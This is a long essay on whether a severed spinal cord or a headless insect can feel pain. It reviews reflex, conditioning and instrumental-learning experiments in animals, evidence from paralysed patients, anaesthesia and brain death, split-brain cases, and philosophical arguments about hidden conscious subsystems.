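Sherrington also cut all the sensory nerve roots of the scratching leg, and the foot still scratched in the right direction. The cord was therefore aiming the foot mainly by signals from the irritated skin, and it didn't need feedback from the leg. Similarly well-aimed movements in frogs had impressed Pflüger, and Sherrington could now explain much of how they worked.

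He then set reflexes against each other. A needle prick to the sole made the leg draw up, while a smooth, harmless touch on the same sole made it straighten. When he pricked the foot and tickled the shoulder together, the leg usually withdrew, although a strong tickle could displace a weak withdrawal. Both reflexes need the same motor neurons, which Sherrington called the "final common path". IBRO's *The History of Reflexes Part 2* (2018) describes a motor neuron's cell body as computing "a sort of algebraic sum" of opposite effects. An isolated cord can therefore give injury priority over other stimuli, depending on how strong each one is.

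### Why Sherrington avoided the word "pain"

The stimuli most likely to hurt an intact animal produced the most dominant reflexes in a spinal one. Sherrington called the nerves responsible "noci-ceptive", after the harmful stimulus. He avoided the natural name "pain-nerves" because nobody could show that the spinal reaction involved any sensation. The modern term "nociception" comes from his word.

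He chose that word carefully, but he was less careful elsewhere. Just before introducing it, he wrote that in the spinal animal pain is "of course non-existent". A few pages later he wrote that it is "as impossible to disprove as to prove" that mental events accompany a spinal animal's reactions. Only the second statement fits his evidence, because the rhythms, delays and nerve paths he measured would have been the same whether or not the cord felt the prick.

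Sherrington thought Darwin had changed the argument since Pflüger and Lotze. Natural selection explains how a useful reflex can arise without anyone choosing it, so a reflex that serves a purpose is no longer evidence of a mind. He was right about that, but natural selection also shaped the behaviour of intact animals that do feel pain, so a reflex's evolutionary origin is not evidence that feeling is absent.

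In practice, physiologists came to define a reflex as anything an animal could still do after its spinal cord was cut off from its brain, and they assumed that reflexes were unfelt. This definition is a convenient way to sort behaviour by the tissue it needs, but it doesn't show that the cord feels nothing. Sherrington wrote that when the spinal dog scratches, its leg "plays the pantomime of feeling; but no feeling comes to pass". He reasoned that the cut had detached both leg and back from consciousness, by which he meant the consciousness that depends on the brain. Lewes would have agreed that they were cut off from the brain's consciousness, but he would have asked whether the cord could feel on its own.

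Physiologists have since abandoned one part of Sherrington's account, the idea that reflexes are fixed. *The Relationship Between Emotion Processing and Flexor Afferent Responses in Upper Limbs* (2026) describes them as flexible and notes that pleasant and unpleasant stimuli alter the size of the withdrawal reflex.

### Cats that snarled without a cerebrum

Sherrington also worked on animals that had kept their brainstem. He and the American psychologist Robert Woodworth removed the cerebral hemispheres and part of the thalamus from deeply anaesthetised cats, then let the anaesthetic wear off. In *A pseudaffective reflex and its spinal path*, Woodworth and Sherrington (1904) called the resulting behaviour "pseudaffective", meaning that it imitates emotion.

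When the experimenters stimulated a nerve in the hind leg, a cat might turn its head towards that leg, open its mouth, draw back its lips, snap its jaws and snarl, or sometimes cry plaintively. Its pupils widened and its blood pressure rose briefly. The movements died away quickly, in some cases after a few weaker repetitions, and never amounted to an effective attack or escape. The cats never purred, whatever the experimenters did. Sherrington added that a dog without cerebral hemispheres, which Friedrich Goltz had kept alive for months, growled at almost any touch, even when lifted from its cage to be fed. It also spat out meat laced with bitter quinine. Goltz never saw it show pleasure. Sherrington suggested that "pain centres seem to lie lower than pleasure centres".

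In *Subcortical expressive reflexes and their spinal pathways*, a summary from the same year, Woodworth concluded that these signs of pain and anger are "not dependent on the organ of consciousness". That follows only if the removed part of the brain contains the organ of consciousness. The experiment shows that a cat can snarl without its hemispheres, but not whether a brainstem can support a feeling.

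The two men nevertheless used the snarl to trace how pain signals travel through the cord, reasoning that any stimulus that made a decerebrate cat snarl would have caused pain in an intact one. They cut different parts of the cord and checked whether stimulating the leg still produced the reaction. Cutting the bundles at the back of the cord made no appreciable difference, but cutting both side columns abolished the reaction. Signals from each leg ran up both sides of the cord, with more on the opposite side.

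Another of Sherrington's experiments suggests what he accepted as evidence of real emotion. He cut a dog's spinal cord and vagus nerves, so its brain received almost no signals from its internal organs or from the skin and muscles behind its shoulders. The dog still raged at an unwelcome visitor, greeted its attendant with delight, and refused to eat dog meat hidden in its usual bowl of milk. He thought its anger was real because its growling led to an apparently purposeful advance and attack. The decerebrate cat's reactions were brief and led to no further action.

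This resembles the answer to Lewes's dilemma that relies on many signs taken together, and it is a reasonable way to compare the two animals. It works less well for the spinal dog. The dog's hind foot finds the irritated spot and keeps scratching it, which is more effective than a snarl that never becomes a bite, yet Sherrington thought the scratching even less likely to involve feeling.

### What the brainstem adds to the cord

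Much of the difference between a decerebrate animal and a spinal one is trivial, since a cord cut off from the head can't control the jaws or voice. A more useful test would use a movement the cord can make by itself.

In the formalin test, the experimenter injects a small amount of formalin, an irritant, into a rat's paw. The rat flinches for several minutes, becomes quieter, and then reacts again for much longer. Manning, Morgan and Franklin (1994), in *Morphine analgesia in the formalin test*, describe the test as a model of prolonged pain from tissue injury, unlike a pinprick or a hot plate. According to *Standardization of the rat paw formalin test for the evaluation of analgesics*, cutting the spinal cord only partly reduced the early flinching but abolished the late phase.

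In 1992 Matthies and Franklin cut through rats' brains just in front of the pons and found that the decerebrate animals still reacted to formalin, although morphine no longer reduced the reaction.

| Test | Cord alone | Cord and brainstem |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful stimulus to a hind foot | Leg draws up | Head also turns to the spot; the animal may snap or bite |
| Voice and face | Outside the cord's control | Snarls, cries, drawn-back lips, wide pupils |
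| Formalin in a paw | Some early flinching, no late phase | Reaction persists, and morphine does not reduce it |
| Signs of pleasure | None reported | None found |

The formalin result is the most informative because the spinal rats could still flinch, which shows they had the muscles and circuits for the movement. They lost the response that continues long after the injection. A general loss of excitability after the cut might explain part of this, but it would have to leave some of the early flinching intact. If a lasting response to injury is a better sign of pain than a quick jerk, this result weakens the case that the isolated cord feels pain.

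The late phase may need the brainstem only for the chemicals it normally supplies to keep the cord's neurons excitable, so the brainstem isn't necessarily where pain is felt. The results being compared also come from different laboratories, which may have scored the rats' behaviour differently. Morphine's failure in decerebrate rats doesn't settle whether their reaction was pain. Manning and colleagues injected the drug into many parts of intact rats' brains and traced its effect in this test to sites in the forebrain and midbrain. Decerebration removes much of that tissue, so the drug could fail whether or not the rats' reaction was pain.

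### Can a severed cord be conditioned?

Even people who accepted all of Sherrington's results could point out that the spinal cord, unlike the brain, seemed unable to learn. In 1940 the American psychologists Shurrager and Culler challenged this. They gave spinal dogs a mild stimulus to the tail, followed by a shock to a hind paw, and watched a thigh muscle. They reported that after many pairings the muscle twitched in response to the tail stimulus alone. This would be classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Pavlov had studied in intact dogs.

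Other researchers were not convinced. Kellogg and colleagues tried to condition leg movements in dogs that had lived longer with a severed cord, and failed. A simpler explanation for the original result was that a series of shocks might make the whole cord more excitable, so that almost any stimulus would produce a twitch. In that case the dog would not have learned anything about the tail stimulus in particular.

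In 1970, Groves and Thompson proposed an explanation for such changes, based largely on experiments on spinal cats. If the experimenter repeats a weak stimulus to the skin, the leg's withdrawal gradually shrinks, which is called habituation. If the stimulus is strong, the withdrawal may grow before it shrinks, and the growth is called sensitisation. They proposed that these are separate processes. Habituation takes place in the pathway from that particular stimulus to the response, while sensitisation raises responsiveness more widely. The size of the movement at any moment depends on both. Neither process requires the animal to connect one event with another, so neither counts as conditioning, and anyone who claims to have conditioned a cord has to rule out both.

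Richard Thompson, Michael Patterson and their colleagues then did this with a better comparison group. By Grau and colleagues' account, the experimenters stimulated one leg nerve weakly, which made the leg bend slightly, then stimulated another nerve more strongly, which made it bend hard. A second group received the same two stimuli, but never together. The weak stimulus came to produce a stronger response in the paired group, and the difference remained when the experimenters tested both groups in the same way. If the strong stimulus had merely sensitised the cord, both groups should have changed alike.

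Two further results support the same conclusion. Giving the strong stimulus first and the weak one second produced no learning, although the two were just as close in time. After successful training, repeating the weak stimulus alone made the learned response fade, as it does in intact animals. This is good evidence that a severed cord can register the order of two stimuli.

Some researchers still deny that this is true learning, because the weak stimulus already bent the leg a little before training. The cord may only have strengthened an existing response, whereas a dog that salivates at a bell has apparently formed a new connection. Grau and colleagues reply that the contrast is less clear. In a standard experiment on intact animals, a tone comes to produce a blink after being paired with a puff of air to the eye, but closer testing usually shows that the tone already had some tendency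 to produce a blink before training. They agree, however, that learning in the cord is much more constrained than learning that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that can connect events across gaps in time and record where and when they happened.

### Horridge's headless insects

An insect has a brain in its head and a chain of smaller nerve centres, called ganglia, along the underside of its body, so cutting off the head leaves something like a spinal animal. Sherrington had already collected examples of what such insects can do. A headless bee can sting quite accurately at the spot where someone touches it, and a decapitated fly cleans its wings and then lifts its forelegs as if to brush its missing head.

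In *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects* (1962), the zoologist Adrian Horridge asked whether headless insects could learn. He noted that headless cockroaches and locusts can still walk and turn themselves over, so the ganglia must control leg posture in some detail. If that detail never reaches the brain, any lasting adjustment of posture may have to happen in the ganglia.

He described the full experiment in a second paper, *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*. He hung up headless insects in pairs and wired each pair in series, so that the same current passed through both. The first insect received regular shocks while its foot was below a certain height. In the usual version of the apparatus, according to Oklahoma State University, a wire on the leg completes the circuit when it dips into a solution underneath. The second insect received the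 same shocks, whatever the position of its own leg.

Over about half an hour, the first insect held its leg up for longer and longer, and the shocks became less frequent. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge separated the pair and rewired them so that each insect's own leg controlled its shocks. The insects that had controlled the shocks earlier now received fewer than their partners, especially at the start of the retest, before the partners had time to learn. He got similar results when he trained one leg and retested a leg on a different body segment. Horridge concluded that the ganglia can associate a leg position with punishment without a brain.

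### What the yoked partner rules out, and what it does not

The second insect in each pair is a yoked control, which gets the same shocks at the same moments as the first. Without it, a raised leg would prove very little, since shocks might lift any leg by irritating the nerves or tiring the muscles that lower it. Both insects undergo those effects, but only the first can connect the shocks with its leg's position. If the two then differ, that connection seems to be the cause.

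In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church found a flaw in this reasoning, and in 1976 he and Lerner applied his criticism to headless cockroaches. The trained and yoked insects are not in equivalent positions, because only the trained insect can stop the shocks, which it does for both by lifting its leg.

Suppose that no insect learns anything, that shocks simply make a leg rise for a while, and that some insects need more shocks than others. The trained insect gets shocks until its leg rises. Its partner gets the same number, which will sometimes be too few to raise its own leg. On average, the trained insects will therefore hold their legs higher, even though none has connected the shock with the leg's position. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias, because it is built into the design.

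Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, found that small differences in water height can greatly change the results of such experiments. He used cockroaches with a single remaining leg and a dish of salt water below it. Trained insects soon kept the leg mostly out of the water, dipping it for about 7 seconds a minute when the task was easy, but for about 25 seconds when he raised the water by 3 millimetres. According to Willner, no earlier study had reported controlling for these differences. They may explain why some laboratories found that headless cockroaches learned better than intact ones.

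Willner then let trained insects rest without shocks before retraining them. After rests of up to half an hour, they needed fewer shocks than the first time, which looks like memory. But their legs came down slowly after training, so many began the second session with the leg already partly raised. When he allowed for this, the length of the rest no longer had a significant effect. He also mentions that Eisenstein and Cohen had earlier found a very similar reduction in preparations from which they had removed the leg's own ganglion, so a memory in that ganglion could not have produced their result.

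Cockroaches usually lift the leg when briefly shocked, so Willner trained them to lower it instead, a harder test of whether they were merely reacting. The trained insects still kept the leg in the water for about 19 seconds a minute more than their yoked partners, but they showed no sign of remembering after a 15-minute break. Insects trained to lower the leg and then immediately made to lift it received about 128 shocks, compared with 68 for those that had a 15-minute break first. Some effect of the first task lasted long enough to interfere with the second, but it was gone within 15 minutes.

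The yoked insects also retained some effect of their shocks, because when Willner gave them control, they did worse than insects that had never been shocked. In the lifting task, this impairment lasted up to an hour. The trained insects in Horridge's retest may therefore have done better partly because the earlier shocks had impaired their partners. A third group with no earlier shocks would separate this impairment from the effect of training, and later experimenters included one when they trained rats with severed spinal cords. Horridge's result with a second leg is harder to explain by a leg being slow to come down, but Church's objection still applies, and the partners' impairment may still have contributed.

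Willner thought it safest to keep an open mind about whether headless cockroaches learn, which seems right for Horridge's original experiment. The results of the lowering task make brief learning fairly likely, but that task also used yoked controls, and Willner thought the insects' direct reactions to shock might still explain the results.

### Learning as a sign of feeling

By 1990 the evidence for learning without a brain was stronger for the vertebrate spinal cord than for the headless insect, because Thompson compared paired with unpaired stimuli and so did not rely on a yoked control. Since the severed cord could be conditioned too, anyone who took simple conditioning as evidence of feeling in a worm or an insect faced Lewes's dilemma again.

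One response is to require a more demanding kind of learning. Willner cites experiments in which intact cockroaches remembered a conditioned response for eight days and a maze for several weeks, far longer than his headless ones remembered anything. Nobody had shown that a severed cord could learn a route, or connect two events separated by a long gap. These are real differences in ability, but it takes a further argument to connect them with pain. A creature might suffer and forget within minutes, and this work gives no reason why remembering an injury for a week should require having felt it.

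## What paralysed patients, anaesthesia and brain death show

People can say what they feel, unlike frogs or headless cockroaches. This is why Huxley built his case on injured patients and why most doctors are confident that a severed cord feels nothing. But a paralysed patient's report comes only from the nervous system above the injury, so a piece of human evidence may show that there was no feeling, or only that none was reported.

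### Harm that a paralysed person does not feel

When people with a complete spinal injury say that a pinprick to the foot did not hurt, there is no good reason to doubt them. They are awake, have nothing to gain by hiding pain, and describe pain above the injury in the ordinary way. Their reports show that they feel nothing when the leg pulls back, but they would say the same even if the cord below the injury felt pain.

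People with spinal cord injuries high in the back or neck can also have a severe bodily reaction to harm they do not feel, called autonomic dysreflexia. An overfull bladder, a blocked catheter or a pressure sore sends signals into the cord below the injury, and the cord's own circuits respond by tightening blood vessels across the lower body, which raises blood pressure. The brain detects the rise and slows the heart, but its signals to relax the vessels cannot get past the injury. Without treatment, the high pressure can cause a stroke. Jinks and colleagues (2005), in *Drastic Decrease in Isoflurane Minimum Alveolar Concentration*, place the risk at injuries above roughly the seventh of the cord's twelve chest segments.

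The reaction may give the patient a pounding headache and a flushed face, but the patient may still not feel the bladder or the sore that set it off. Dysreflexia is therefore a reason not to treat raised blood pressure or sweating as a sign of pain in a creature that cannot speak. Anyone who considers these good signs has to accept that something in the patient's lower body is in pain, which is Lewes's dilemma again.

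Many people with complete spinal cord injuries feel pain in their legs, sometimes a severe burning pain, even though they cannot feel a touch on the same skin. This pain more likely comes from tissue above the injury, where nerve cells that have lost their normal input can become overactive, than from the cord below it. The person feels the pain and can describe it, so the activity behind it must be in the brain or able to reach it, and a fully severed lower cord has no route to the brain. The brain places the pain in the legs, just as an amputee may feel pain in a missing foot.

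In other patients the injury is less complete than it appears on examination, and a few surviving fibres may be enough to carry pain signals to the brain. *Pain perception in a man with total corpus callosum transection* (Stein, Price and Gazzaniga, 1989) cites a case in which injury had divided almost the whole cord and spared only a small part of one pain pathway. That patient could still feel pain from both sides of the body. In such a case the lower cord passes signals to the brain, as it does in a healthy person, so the patient's pain is not evidence that the lower cord itself feels anything.

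### The dose that stops a patient moving

Anaesthetists measure the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic by its minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients no longer move when a surgeon cuts them. Two experiments published in 1993 showed that the drug prevents this movement mostly by acting outside the brain.

Rampil and colleagues (1993), in *Anesthetic potency (MAC) is independent of forebrain structures in the rat*, anaesthetised 14 rats with isoflurane, opened their skulls and found the dose at which each rat stopped moving when they clamped its tail. They then sucked out the forebrain of seven of the rats and went on testing for up to eleven hours. The dose these seven needed did not change detectably compared with the other seven. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest change, but it rules out the idea that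 isoflurane stops this movement mainly by acting on the forebrain.

Antognini and Schwartz took the opposite approach and gave isoflurane mainly to the brains of six goats. They chose goats because the arteries along the spine carry little blood to the brain, which let them isolate the head's circulation. They drained blood from the head, used a machine to add oxygen and isoflurane, and returned the blood to the brain. They stopped giving the drug through the lungs. Then they clamped a dewclaw, one of the small claws above the hoof. To stop the goats moving, they needed more than twice the usual concentration of isoflurane in the blood going to the brain.

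| What the experimenters did | Isoflurane needed to stop movement before | And afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the forebrain (rats) | 1.26% | No detectable change |
| Gave the drug mainly to the head (goats) | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Gave the head very little of the drug (goats) | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Cut the cord in the chest (rats, tail clamp) | 1.4% | Under 0.5% at three days, 0.7% at two and four weeks |

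The last two rows are harder to interpret. If isoflurane acted only on the cord, cutting the cord should not change the dose needed to prevent movement. Rampil found no change in 1994 after freezing through the cord low in the neck, but Jinks and colleagues found a large drop. When awake, their rats kicked vigorously with both hind legs and flicked their tails away from heat at least as fast as before the operation, so weakness does not explain the drop. Jinks and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Rampil counted the withdrawal of a single leg as a movement, whereas they required both hind legs to move. In their own rats, single withdrawals persisted at 80 to 90 per cent of the original dose.

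On their account, isoflurane suppresses the spinal cord directly, but the brain under isoflurane sends down signals that partly counteract this. Removing the brain's influence therefore makes the drug more effective. This also explains the third row, where the goats' brains were only lightly drugged and so counteracted the drug less, and a smaller dose stopped the animals moving.

The spinal cord is sensitive to anaesthetics in people too. Kammer and colleagues, in *Preferential spinal effect of anesthetics*, gave volunteers doses of propofol and sevoflurane too low to anaesthetise them. The drugs strongly reduced spinal motor responses but only slightly changed the electrical activity of the cortex.

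So a patient who moves during an operation is not necessarily in pain, and one who lies still is not necessarily unconscious. The experiments show that movement and consciousness in the brain can occur separately. They do not test whether the cord has any consciousness of its own, and the researchers assumed that it has none. For instance, when Jinks and colleagues blocked rats' cords by cooling them, they would not go below 60 per cent of the usual dose of anaesthetic, for ethical reasons, and they took the lack of spontaneous movement as a sign that the rats were not in pain. Spontaneous movement, which Lewes relied on in 1858, is no better a test now of whether the cord feels anything below the block.

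The same laboratory found that isoflurane, near the dose that stops movement, barely changes how nerve cells in the dorsal horn respond to harmful stimuli. It seems to act further forward in the cord, on the interneurons and motor neurons that produce the movement. If the same is true of people, the dorsal horn of a patient under isoflurane still responds to the surgeon's cuts even though the legs don't move. Someone who thinks that this kind of processing is enough for pain would have to conclude that something suffers in a great many operations, which makes the hidden-subject idea harder to accept but does not refute it.

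The anaesthetised spinal cord is also active when nobody is touching the animal. McPherson and Bandres (2021), in *Spontaneous neural synchrony links intrinsic spinal sensory and motor networks during unconsciousness*, recorded from the lower cords of 24 anaesthetised rats and found that nerve cells in the sensory and motor regions fired in coordinated patterns that chance could not explain. If the rats felt nothing, organised activity of this sort is poor evidence of feeling.

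### Movements after brain death

Doctors declare brain death when the brain has permanently stopped working, even though a ventilator keeps the heart beating. The spinal cord may still be alive along its whole length, with no working brain above it. *Organ and tissue DBD*, Organ Donation New Zealand's guidance for hospital staff, lists movements the cord can still produce. The most dramatic is the Lazarus sign, in which both arms bend and the hands rise above the chest, sometimes while the trunk, hips and knees bend as well. The toes may ripple one after another, the head may turn, and the shoulders and ribs may move as if the donor were trying to breathe. A painful stimulus to a limb or bending the neck can trigger these movements. According to a case guide from the Society for Pediatric Anesthesia (2024), up to half of donors show such movements.

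Staff use anatomy to tell these movements apart from signs of a working brain. If pressing on the chest makes the face move, the donor is not brain-dead, because that response has to pass through the brainstem. If there is any doubt, ODNZ requires a scan of blood flow in the brain.

Brain-dead donors usually receive a muscle-blocking drug for organ removal, and often an anaesthetic gas or an opioid as well. ODNZ recommends the muscle blocker and the gas, with an opioid in some cases, to stop the body's movements and prevent surges in blood pressure that could damage the organs. It tells staff that this is not true anaesthesia, because brain-dead people are not conscious and cannot feel pain. The German Ethics Council considers anaesthetic drugs unnecessary for these donors. Others argue that the donor's dignity requires these drugs, and that they spare staff the distress of seeing the body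 react.

The practical case for the drugs is also uncertain. Several small studies, of 10 to 14 donors each, found that blood pressure rose after the first cut. But in 85 donors at a German university hospital between 2010 and 2025, the median heart rate was 94 beats a minute before the cut, 93 during it and 95 15 minutes later, and blood pressure did not rise either. The opioid made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because opioids given into the blood relieve pain largely through the brain. The gas lowered heart rate, but it did so before surgery began. Most of these donors had received at least one drug, so their steady readings are weak evidence about how the spinal cord reacts to surgery without drugs.

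The two sides argue mainly about organs, dignity and staff, and both generally accept that the donor feels nothing. This is well founded if it means that the person who has died feels nothing. But brain death is weaker evidence about the cord than paralysis is, because a paralysed patient can at least report that a pinprick did not hurt, while a donor would be silent whether or not the cord felt the knife.

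### The reply that the person speaks only for the brain

None of this evidence rules out a hidden subject in the cord, and Huxley conceded that logic could not rule one out either. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, try to do so with evidence. They cite a 2018 experiment in which Armenta Salas and colleagues passed small currents into the somatosensory cortex of a patient whose spinal injury had paralysed all four limbs. The patient felt sensations of body position, which could not have come from the cord. Neurosurgeons had already found that stimulating the exposed cortex of epilepsy patients produces bodily feelings. Zalucki and colleagues infer that the isolated brain both generates experience and reports it.

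Stimulating the brain without the cord produces bodily feeling, which is good evidence against the idea that the cord produces these feelings and the brain merely reports them. But Lewes would expect the same result, because he held that the injury leaves two separate systems, each with its own sensations.

The stimulation experiment shows that a person's bodily feelings don't require the cord, and the unfelt pinprick shows that activity in the cord is not enough to produce them. Both findings are about the person's feelings, because only the person can report any.

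The brain evidence still has some bearing on the cord. Zalucki and colleagues point out that the sense of body position depends on several regions of cortex beyond the one the experimenters stimulated, and that strokes in those regions disturb it. If even a plain bodily sensation needs so many brain regions, it would be surprising for a cord with none of them to produce pain. The weakness of this argument is that the evidence covers only feelings that people report, so it would miss any feeling that nobody could report.

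### Split-brain patients

In one well-known case, part of a nervous system seems to have experiences that the speaking part may not know about. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, one hemisphere can be unaware of a touch that the other has registered. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, so the right is somewhat like the hidden subject.

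Stein, Price and Gazzaniga tested pain in such a patient, a 33-year-old man known as J.W. Both his hemispheres could understand language, but only the left could produce speech. The experimenters applied five-second pulses of heat, from 43 to 51°C, to his face, wrists, hands and feet. They tested the left hemisphere by asking him to rate the pain aloud on a scale of ten. They tested the right by flashing a line in the left half of his visual field for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes to it, and having him mark the pain's intensity on it by pointing with his left hand. They varied the line's direction between trials to make it harder for one hemisphere to cue the other.

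Both hemispheres rated heat on the opposite side of the body similarly. They rated heat on the same side much lower until it became intense, at around 49 to 51°C, when J.W. called it bothersome and annoying. The difference between sides was greater for harmless touch. His left hemisphere named the correct toe 75 per cent of the time when the experimenters touched the right foot, but only 24 per cent of the time, about chance, when they touched the left. Stein and colleagues conclude that intense pain reaches each hemisphere by routes that do not cross the corpus callosum.

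Philosophers disagree about whether a split-brain patient is two subjects or one. On either view, the case gives some support to those who argue for a hidden subject in the cord, because it shows that the speaking part of a brain can't always report what the rest of the nervous system feels. But the evidence for feeling is stronger in the right hemisphere than in the cord. The right hemisphere understood a question about pain and answered it with graded ratings that matched those of the speaking hemisphere. It is also nearly a mirror image of a hemisphere that we already credit with feeling. The cord can't answer such a question, and it has no similar counterpart that we already credit with feeling.

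We should be careful about how much we infer from the missing answer, though. Understanding a rating scale takes language, so a cord could not do it even if it felt a great deal, and neither could a newborn baby. The anatomical difference is a better reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Could one nervous system contain many subjects?

Some writers think hidden subjects may be common. The philosopher Derek Shiller has used the term "hidden qualia" for experiences that their owner cannot introspect. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and machines, uses "suffering subroutines" for simple parts of a larger system that may themselves suffer. On his website Reducing Suffering, he argues that no sharp line separates a human being from simpler systems that take in information, process it and act on it. He thinks the gut's nervous system, which runs largely outside our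 awareness, plausibly has some consciousness of its own.

His best argument uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China, linked by radio, each play the part of a nerve cell and together reproduce the workings of a brain. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role between inputs, outputs and other mental states, should say that the whole network is conscious. The citizens remain conscious too, but the network has no access to their thoughts. They might be exhausted and miserable while the mind they make up is content. So a part can be conscious even though the whole cannot detect it. This is a good reply to the claim that the cord cannot feel because we would know if it did. But we know that the citizens are conscious because they are people, and the argument gives no reason to think that the cord feels anything.

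Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, assess the idea for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species. They set out the case for it in two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

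Carl Shulman supports the first premise by arguing that many parts of the human brain are at least as complex as an insect's brain, so anyone who thinks insects might be conscious should think the same of those parts.

Only the first premise matters for a severed cord, because the cord really is operating in isolation. The second premise implies that if a severed cord feels pain, then so does the cord of every healthy person who steps on a nail, in addition to the pain the person feels. Some philosophers avoid this result with a rule that no conscious being can be part of another. Under that rule, a cord capable of feeling would feel nothing while it was attached and would start to feel at the moment of injury. Both results are hard to believe, though neither is contradictory.

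Large numbers can make the hypothesis seem important even to people who think it very unlikely. Fischer and colleagues give an example in which someone assigns a probability of 0.05 to each premise, and another 0.05 to the claim that the brain divides into conscious parts of 10,000 neurons each, about the size of the smallest insect brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which makes 8.6 million possible subjects. Multiplying by 0.05 three times leaves about 1,075, and adding the ordinary person gives 1,076 expected subjects per brain. The same calculation for the spinal cord's 200 million neurons gives 2.5. These totals depend almost entirely on the assumed size of a subject, for which there is no evidence. The calculation therefore shows how sensitive such estimates are to that assumption, but very little about spinal cords.

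Fischer and colleagues themselves give the hypothesis a very low probability, for two main reasons. One is that theories of consciousness support hidden subjects less than they appear to. Scientists usually develop these theories by finding what happens in the brain when people report an experience and does not happen when they report none. This identifies a correlate of reported experience in humans. It does not show that anything else with the same feature, such as a small cluster of neurons, is conscious. But a correlate found through reports also cannot show that a cord without it feels nothing.

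Their other reason is that functionalism requires a system to perform the right functions, whatever its size and complexity. A fruit fly's brain evolved to keep a whole fly alive by connecting its senses to its actions. A clump of human neurons of the same size evolved to do a small job for a much larger system, so there is no reason to expect it to be organised like a fly's brain. Some functions that may be necessary for pain, such as selective attention, probably occur only once or a few times in a brain.

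This objection is persuasive against an arbitrary clump of cortex, but the spinal cord has its own sensory input and its own muscles, and it uses them to protect part of the body. In those respects it resembles a small animal more than visual cortex does. However, it evolved inside an animal whose brain already made injury unpleasant and steered the whole body away from it. The objection therefore lowers the probability that the cord feels pain, though by less than it does for most parts of the brain.

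### How low the probability should be

People who reject the hidden subject often appeal to simplicity. If physiologists can explain a withdrawal without mentioning a feeling, there seems to be no need to add one. But the same reasoning may one day apply to a person who winces and swears. Zalucki and colleagues already come close to applying it to hunger in mammals, since they expect the circuitry, not the feeling of hunger, to explain why an animal looks for food. It is also not obvious which general rule is simpler, because "every nervous system that processes harm feels pain" is shorter than any rule that picks out only certain arrangements of neurons.

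A lack of evidence that an isolated cord feels pain counts against the idea only to the extent that we would expect evidence if it did. Paralysed patients don't report such pain, but this is not evidence against it, because they couldn't report what an isolated cord felt. Spinal rats lack the late reaction to formalin, which is weak evidence against it, though the loss of chemicals from the brainstem may explain this.

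The strongest reason to think an isolated spinal cord is unlikely to feel pain is still Huxley's inference from human patients, whose known feelings all depend on the brain. These cases could not have revealed feelings that patients were unable to report. Even so, the inference justifies giving a severed human cord a much lower probability of pain than an intact frog, whose brain has the same general plan as ours.

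How much lower is unclear. Tomasik doesn't think there is a hidden fact to find. He thinks "suffering" fits simple systems slightly, as "chair" slightly fits a boulder on a beach, and that we should weigh their interests by how well the word fits. Someone who thinks the acid either hurts the spinal frog or doesn't will want a probability instead, but we can't use the human evidence to distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in a hundred thousand. Fischer and colleagues call such probabilities fragile, because a new argument could shift them a long way and no available observation would shift them back.

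## The severed spinal cord learns, 1998 to 2024

Evidence from patients makes pain in a severed cord unlikely but doesn't show how unlikely, so it still matters what the cord can do by itself. By the 1990s there was good evidence that it could link one stimulus with another. It was much more doubtful that it could do instrumental learning, in which an animal changes what it does because of what follows. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a bar will press more often. Learning to stop doing whatever brings on a shock is also instrumental learning, and many people would take it as a sign that the animal minds the shock.

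Buerger, Fennessy and Chopin had reported instrumental learning in rats with severed cords. Church and Lerner's criticism of yoked controls also applied to those studies, and most researchers still believed that instrumental learning needs a brain.

### Grau's experiment

James Grau, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, tried again with a version of Horridge's apparatus for rats. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, reported four experiments. The laboratory went on using the method for years, and Grau, Huie and colleagues (2014), in *Metaplasticity and behavior*, describe it roughly as follows:

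1. Cut the rat's spinal cord at the second thoracic level, high in the back and far above the segments that serve the hind legs. Begin training the next day.
2. Lay the rat in an opaque tube with its hind legs hanging free and a belt holding its hindquarters gently in place.
3. Tape a wire to one hind paw so that the bare tip dips into salt water when the leg hangs down. Contact with the water closes a circuit, and a computer records that the leg is down.
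4. Whenever the circuit closes, shock a muscle at the front of the shin. The shock bends the leg, which lifts the wire out of the water and ends the shock, typically after about 80 milliseconds.
5. Continue for 30 minutes.

Each trained rat has a yoked partner, as in Horridge's experiment. Before training, the experimenters adjust the current so that every rat's leg bends with the same force.

At first the trained rat's leg sinks, touches the water, jerks up and sinks again. Over the half hour it stays up for longer and longer, so the rat gets fewer shocks. The yoked rat's leg shows no such change. The laboratory scores each minute with a simple formula:

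Response duration = (60 − seconds in the water) ÷ (number of times the leg bent + 1)

A leg that drops 29 times in a minute, for 80 milliseconds each time, scores about 1.9 seconds. A leg that drops once scores just under 30, and one that never drops scores 60. *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord* reports a later repetition with eight trained and eight yoked female rats. The trained rats averaged 37 seconds, so some of their legs must have stayed up for whole minutes at a time.

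### Ruling out a leg that merely reacts

Church had shown that a leg unable to learn could still spend less time in the water than its yoked partner's. In 2012 Grau and colleagues replied that such a leg would not stay up longer after each shock. If anything, its score would be lower than its partner's, because it would bend more often. They did see this mechanical behaviour with very intense shock. With very weak shock, the rats soon stopped responding, so the learning appears only at intermediate shock intensities.

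In a second test, after training, the experimenters again matched the force of the legs' movements and gave every rat control over its own shocks. Rats that had controlled their shocks during training learned faster than rats that had received none. Horridge's retest had lacked this comparison. The yoked rats failed to learn even though their legs bent more often than any other group's, which gave them plenty of exposure to the connection between leg position and shock.

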